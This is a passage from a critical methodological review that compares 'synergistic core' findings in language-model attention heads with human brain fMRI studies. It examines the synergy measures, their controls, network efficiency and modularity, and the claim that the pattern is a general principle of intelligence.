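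3. Remove each head and each pair from the intact model on the same prompts and compute the interaction. With 100 prompts, this takes about a million runs of a small model.

The scores should then be compared among pairs that link the same two layers, so that depth cannot make the measures agree. Any two different layers have 144 such pairs. If pairs with high persistent synergy also had high synergy about the answer and positive interactions, the three measures would be detecting related properties. If only the layer averages agreed, depth could explain the match. The pairs joining induction head 5.5 to the four S-inhibition heads would be a good place to start, since their interactions are already known.

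## The comparison with the human brain

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took their method and the term "synergistic core" from research on the human brain. Three of them, Andrea Luppi, Pedro Mediano and Fernando Rosas, had worked on that research. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how sound the brain finding is, and on whether the shared method could by itself produce the similarity between the models and the brain.

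### Synergy in the resting brain

In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygenation as an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity. They analysed 15-minute scans of 100 young adults who had no task to perform. The scanner recorded an image every 0.72 seconds. They divided the brain into 232 regions, 200 in the cortex and 32 below it, and averaged the signal within each region. They also filtered out slow drift and fast noise, and corrected for the delay between nerve activity and the blood's response.

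They then computed persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for all 26,796 pairs of regions, using Gaussian formulas and the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule. They used these scores to give each region a synergy-redundancy rank.

The most redundant regions are the touch and movement areas, most visual areas, and the salience network, which includes the insula. The most synergistic regions belong to the default mode network, which is involved in memory and thinking about oneself, and the fronto-parietal control network, which is active in demanding tasks. The orbitofrontal cortex and the tips of the temporal lobes are also synergistic. To link the ranking to mental functions, the researchers used NeuroSynth, a tool that combines the results of thousands of fMRI studies. Redundant regions matched terms such as vision, hearing and motion, while synergistic ones matched social cognition,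 memory and cognitive control.

The ranking held up when they divided the brain differently, left out the correction for blood flow, or reduced each signal to two values. They also ran controls that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report for language models. One randomised the timing of each region's fluctuations, which preserves how slowly the signal changes but removes its correlations with other regions. Another replaced the synergy ranks with random values that had the same negative correlation with the redundancy ranks. Neither control reproduced the links between the ranking and the brain's large-scale organisation, so slow signals alone do not explain the ranking.

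Even with these controls, the way MMI scores slow signals could make a region rank as synergistic simply because its signal is slow and only weakly correlated with the rest of the brain. Randomising the timing would destroy this pattern too, since it removes all the correlations. A stricter control would simulate regions that depend only on their own past, with noise as strongly correlated as in the real data.

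Other measures provide some independent support. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) cites another group that found a similar architecture with an entropy-based decomposition. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* (Varley, Pope and colleagues, 2023) used O-information, which needs no redundancy rule, and found synergistic groups of regions that pairwise correlations do not reveal.

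### Anatomy, genes and other primates

Luppi and colleagues then compared the ranking with other maps of the brain.

| Property | Source of the data | Relation to synergy and redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve-fibre connections | Scans of the same 100 people | Redundancy is stronger between directly connected regions, synergy between regions with no direct connection |
| Expansion of the cortex relative to chimpanzees | 29 chimpanzees and 30 people | Greater in synergistic regions |
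| Brain genes that changed unusually fast in human evolution | Donated brains, 57 regions | More active in synergistic regions |
| Use of glucose beyond what oxygen use predicts | 33 adults | Higher in synergistic regions (rank correlation 0.40) |
| Diversity of receptors for chemical signals | Three donors, 39 areas | Higher in synergistic regions (rank correlation 0.54) |
| Density of synapses | 15 volunteers | Related, but only as a trend after correction |

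Two smooth brain maps can match by chance because neighbouring regions resemble each other. The correction in the last row accounts for this common problem. The researchers rotated one map at random 10,000 times and counted how often the match was as good as the original.

The genetic link may not be specific to the brain. In one version of the analysis, the confidence interval for the correlation is 0.11 to 0.57 for fast-changing genes that are especially active in the brain, and 0.01 to 0.50 for fast-changing genes that are not.

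The result for nerve fibres also has two explanations. Luppi and colleagues suggest that an indirect route gives different streams of information more opportunity to combine. But directly connected regions tend to behave alike, and MMI assigns less synergy to similar signals, so the result would also follow from the measure.

The researchers compared human brains with those of macaques, using 19 scans of 10 awake macaques. Synergy made up a larger share of the total information in human brains than in macaque brains, while the share of redundancy was the same. The prefrontal cortex, which is among the most synergistic areas in humans, tended towards redundancy in macaques.

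The macaque scanner recorded an image only every 2.6 seconds, so the researchers simulated human scans at that speed, and the difference in synergy remained. It also remained when they used only the 28 people whose average correlation between regions fell within the macaque range. But their statistical test counts repeated scans of the same animal as separate data points, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

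The simplest version of the objection about slow signals does not explain this result. If two equally slow signals never interact, their shares of synergy and redundancy always add to 100%, so equal redundancy would mean equal synergy. This rule can fail when the signals change at different speeds.

### Published criticism and the replies

*The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, Neuroskeptic's commentary on an early version of the 2022 paper, argued that two regions could have high synergy without sending each other any signals, because both might receive signals from other regions that do interact. Neuroskeptic recommended analysing more than two regions at once and recording people during complex tasks. The published paper still analyses pairs of regions at rest and lists both extensions as future work. The objection applies at least as well to attention heads, which all read from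 the same residual stream.

In *eLife*'s published reviews of *A Synergistic Workspace for Human Consciousness Revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, one reviewer doubted that fMRI works at the right scale for studying information processing, because each signal summarises the activity of millions of neurons. The researchers replied that they use synergy as a large-scale indicator and do not claim that it causes consciousness.

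The same reviewer asked what synergy means in "a squishy organ like the brain". The researchers replied with an example of two linked units. Stronger coupling between the units should increase synergy, and stronger shared noise increases redundancy. The example is less helpful if its coupling setting also determines how much each unit depends on its own past, as in the linear system that Mediano and colleagues use. Synergy could then increase because the units are more predictable, even if they do not influence each other more.

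Another reviewer objected to the word "core" because it suggests many regions working together, while the method examines only pairs. The researchers answered that the analysis involves four variables, the past and future of each region. But all four come from the same two regions, so the objection still holds, and it applies to language models as well as brains.

### Position between input and output

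Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues match early layers with sensory areas, late layers with motor areas and middle layers with association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information from several sources. They argue that in both the models and the brain, redundancy is highest near the input and output and synergy is highest in between.

The match is reasonable as a rough outline, but some redundant brain regions, such as the insula, do more than carry input or output. "In between" also means different things in the two systems. In a transformer, information cannot return to an earlier layer until the next token. The cortex has no such fixed sequence. Its regions are active at the same time and send signals in both directions, and researchers infer a region's place in the hierarchy from its connections and functions.

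The recordings differ as well.

| | Brain study | Language-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Region with millions of neurons | Attention head or expert |
| Signal | Blood oxygenation, filtered and corrected | Length of the output vector |
| Interval between measurements | 0.72 seconds | One token |
| Length of a recording | 15 minutes, about 1,200 images | 100 tokens |
| Activity during the recording | Rest | Answering prompts |
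| Control for slow signals | Randomised timing | None reported |

The most important difference may be that the people were scanned at rest, while the language models were answering questions. The default mode network is particularly active at rest, and Luppi, Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that resting scans may exaggerate its role in consciousness and understate that of the fronto-parietal network. Recording people's brain activity while they answered similar questions would make the comparison closer.

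These differences could make the similarity more impressive, but only if the method could easily have given a different result. The layer profile meets this condition, because the early checkpoints of Pythia-1B do not have the pattern. The network measures are less convincing.

### Efficiency and modularity

Both studies turn the pairwise scores into two networks with the same units. Links are weighted by synergy in one network and by redundancy in the other. The researchers then compare the networks on two measures.

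Global efficiency measures how easily units can reach one another. It is the average, over all pairs of units, of 1 divided by the length of the shortest route between them. The length of a link is usually defined as 1 divided by its weight, so strong links are short. Modularity measures how well the network divides into separate groups. It is the share of total link weight that falls within groups, minus the share expected by chance, for the division that maximizes this difference.

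Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, are all linked to each other with weight 1. Global efficiency is then 1, and modularity is 0 because no division does better than leaving all four in one group. If the only links are A–B and C–D, four of the six pairs have no route between them, so efficiency falls to 2/6, or 0.33. With each linked pair as a group, all the weight falls within groups, compared with half expected by chance, so modularity is 0.5. Doubling every weight doubles the efficiency but leaves modularity unchanged.

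Luppi and colleagues found that the synergy network in the human brain is more efficient and the redundancy network more modular. Redundancy is stronger within the brain's known subnetworks, and synergy is stronger between them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report the same contrast in efficiency and modularity for every language model they examined, and say it matches the brain "precisely".

The paper describes the result as a property of the synergistic core and the redundant periphery. But the two networks both contain heads from the whole model, so they do not correspond to the middle and outer layers, and the result does not show where in the model the efficient or modular connections are.

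A system whose units never interact can produce the same contrast. Suppose the four units are slow signals, each with a correlation of 0.8 from one moment to the next. A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other because they share noise, and so do C and D, but the two groups are unrelated. Under MMI with Gaussian formulas, the scores and network measures are:

| | Synergy network | Redundancy network |
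|---|---|---|
| Link within a group | 0.95 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Link between groups | 1.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Global efficiency | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| Modularity | 0 | 0.5 |

The synergy network is more efficient, the redundancy network is more modular, and synergy is stronger between groups than within them. All three brain findings appear even though no unit influences another, because they follow from how MMI treats correlation.

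Luppi and colleagues compared their networks with random ones, in which each link had a random weight between zero and the total information for that pair. This comparison would not detect the problem. In the example, the total is 1.47 bits for every pair, so random links would average about half that. Compared with these random networks, the synergy network would still be unusually efficient and the redundancy network unusually modular.

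They also repeated the analysis with each score divided by the pair's total information, which changes only the scale in the example. In another check, they rescaled each network by its strongest link and measured how well it stayed connected as weaker links were removed. The synergy network would do better on this too, because its strongest links join the two groups.

Any collection of slow signals that forms correlated groups could show this contrast in efficiency and modularity, so finding it in both the brain and language models is weak evidence that they process information in the same way. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues could test this by computing both measures for the early Pythia-1B checkpoints. If the contrast is present before the layer profile forms, it cannot be a sign of what the model has learned.

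### Learning and inheritance

Because the layer profile emerges as a language model trains, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues predict that the human core is "an acquired, not innate, pattern". They cite *Emergence of a synergistic scaffold in the brains of human infants* (Varley and colleagues, 2025) as preliminary support.

A pattern that emerges during infancy is not necessarily learned from experience, because a baby's brain also matures physically, partly under genetic control. To separate learning from maturation, researchers could compare infants of the same age since conception who were born at different times, and so have had different amounts of experience outside the womb.

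Evidence from the 2022 study also complicates the prediction. Luppi and colleagues linked synergy to genes, to the expansion of the cortex and to differences between species, which suggests that it is partly inherited. In Pythia-1B, by contrast, only the weights change during training. Brain synergy could depend on both inheritance and learning, but then the similarity to language models would apply to only part of its origin.

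### Vulnerability to damage

Removing synergistic heads from a language model harms its performance more than removing redundant ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say the same is true of the brain, where high-synergy regions are the most vulnerable when people lose consciousness through injury or drugs. They cite a 2024 study by Luppi and colleagues, which addressed a different question.

That study used scans of 15 healthy volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and of 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness. For each pair of regions, the researchers calculated a revised measure of integrated information:

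Φᴿ = I(12; 12′) − I(1; 1′) − I(2; 2′) + persistent redundancy

The first three terms give the information the pair carries about its future beyond what each region carries about its own. The last term corrects for redundancy, which the subtraction would otherwise count twice.

The researchers also divided the synergistic regions into two types. "Gateways" have synergy links to many subnetworks and lie mainly in the default mode network. "Broadcasters" have redundancy links to many subnetworks and lie mainly in the fronto-parietal network. The researchers looked for changes found in both the patients and the anaesthetised volunteers that reversed when the volunteers woke up. All the decreases in Φᴿ that met these conditions involved gateways. Φᴿ increased in the lateral prefrontal cortex, where many broadcasters are, but this result was less consistent across versions of the analysis.

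So only some of the high-synergy regions lost integrated information. In the language-model experiments, researchers damage synergistic units and measure the effect on behaviour. In the brain study, they instead compare people in different states of consciousness to see how integrated information changes. Nobody damaged high-synergy and low-synergy regions to see which mattered more, and the researchers say they do not claim that synergy plays a causal role.

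The measure, Φᴿ, is also different. It is zero for two independent slow signals, so it avoids the most obvious problem with persistent synergy. But if the signals have a correlation of 0.9 and still do not interact, Φᴿ is 0.53 bits. A decrease in Φᴿ during anaesthesia could therefore partly reflect weaker correlation between regions.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also expect synergistic regions to be prone to disease, and they mention frontotemporal dementia and the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease. This confuses how likely a region is to become diseased with how much its loss harms the whole. The theory predicts only that losing a synergistic region does more harm.

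A better test is their prediction that disrupting the human synergistic core with stimulation would impair a person's ability to apply a learned rule in a new context, but not the ability to carry out the task already learned. Comparing the effects with those of equally strong stimulation of redundant regions would make the brain evidence much more comparable to the ablation experiments.

### From likeness to a general principle

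Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that brains and language models developed synergistic cores independently, despite being made of different materials and learning in different ways. They see this as a sign that such cores are computationally necessary and conclude that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence. The argument has some force, because a pattern that recurs in unrelated systems often has a common cause. A system that must take in information, combine it and produce an output might well develop a distinct middle stage.

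Zhang and colleagues use the same two atoms but draw conclusions only about transformers. They treat the difference between the scores "only as an operational criterion" for identifying components. They borrow the idea of plasticity from neuroscience, but only to describe whether a model can lose components without performing much worse. The usefulness of their ablation results doesn't depend on whether the brain has a synergistic core.

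The larger claim needs evidence that the pattern distinguishes intelligent systems from others. Macaque brains also have the efficient synergy network, the modular redundancy network and the redundant sensory and motor areas, so on these measures language models resemble macaques as much as they resemble people. The two species differed instead in the share of total information that is synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report this share for language models, and it cannot be calculated from their ranks.

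Researchers could measure the share in models of different ability, using the same text and the same number of units. They could also apply the full procedure to data from systems that nobody considers intelligent, such as temperature records from weather stations. Temperatures change slowly and are correlated within regions, so they may well produce an efficient synergy network and a modular redundancy network.
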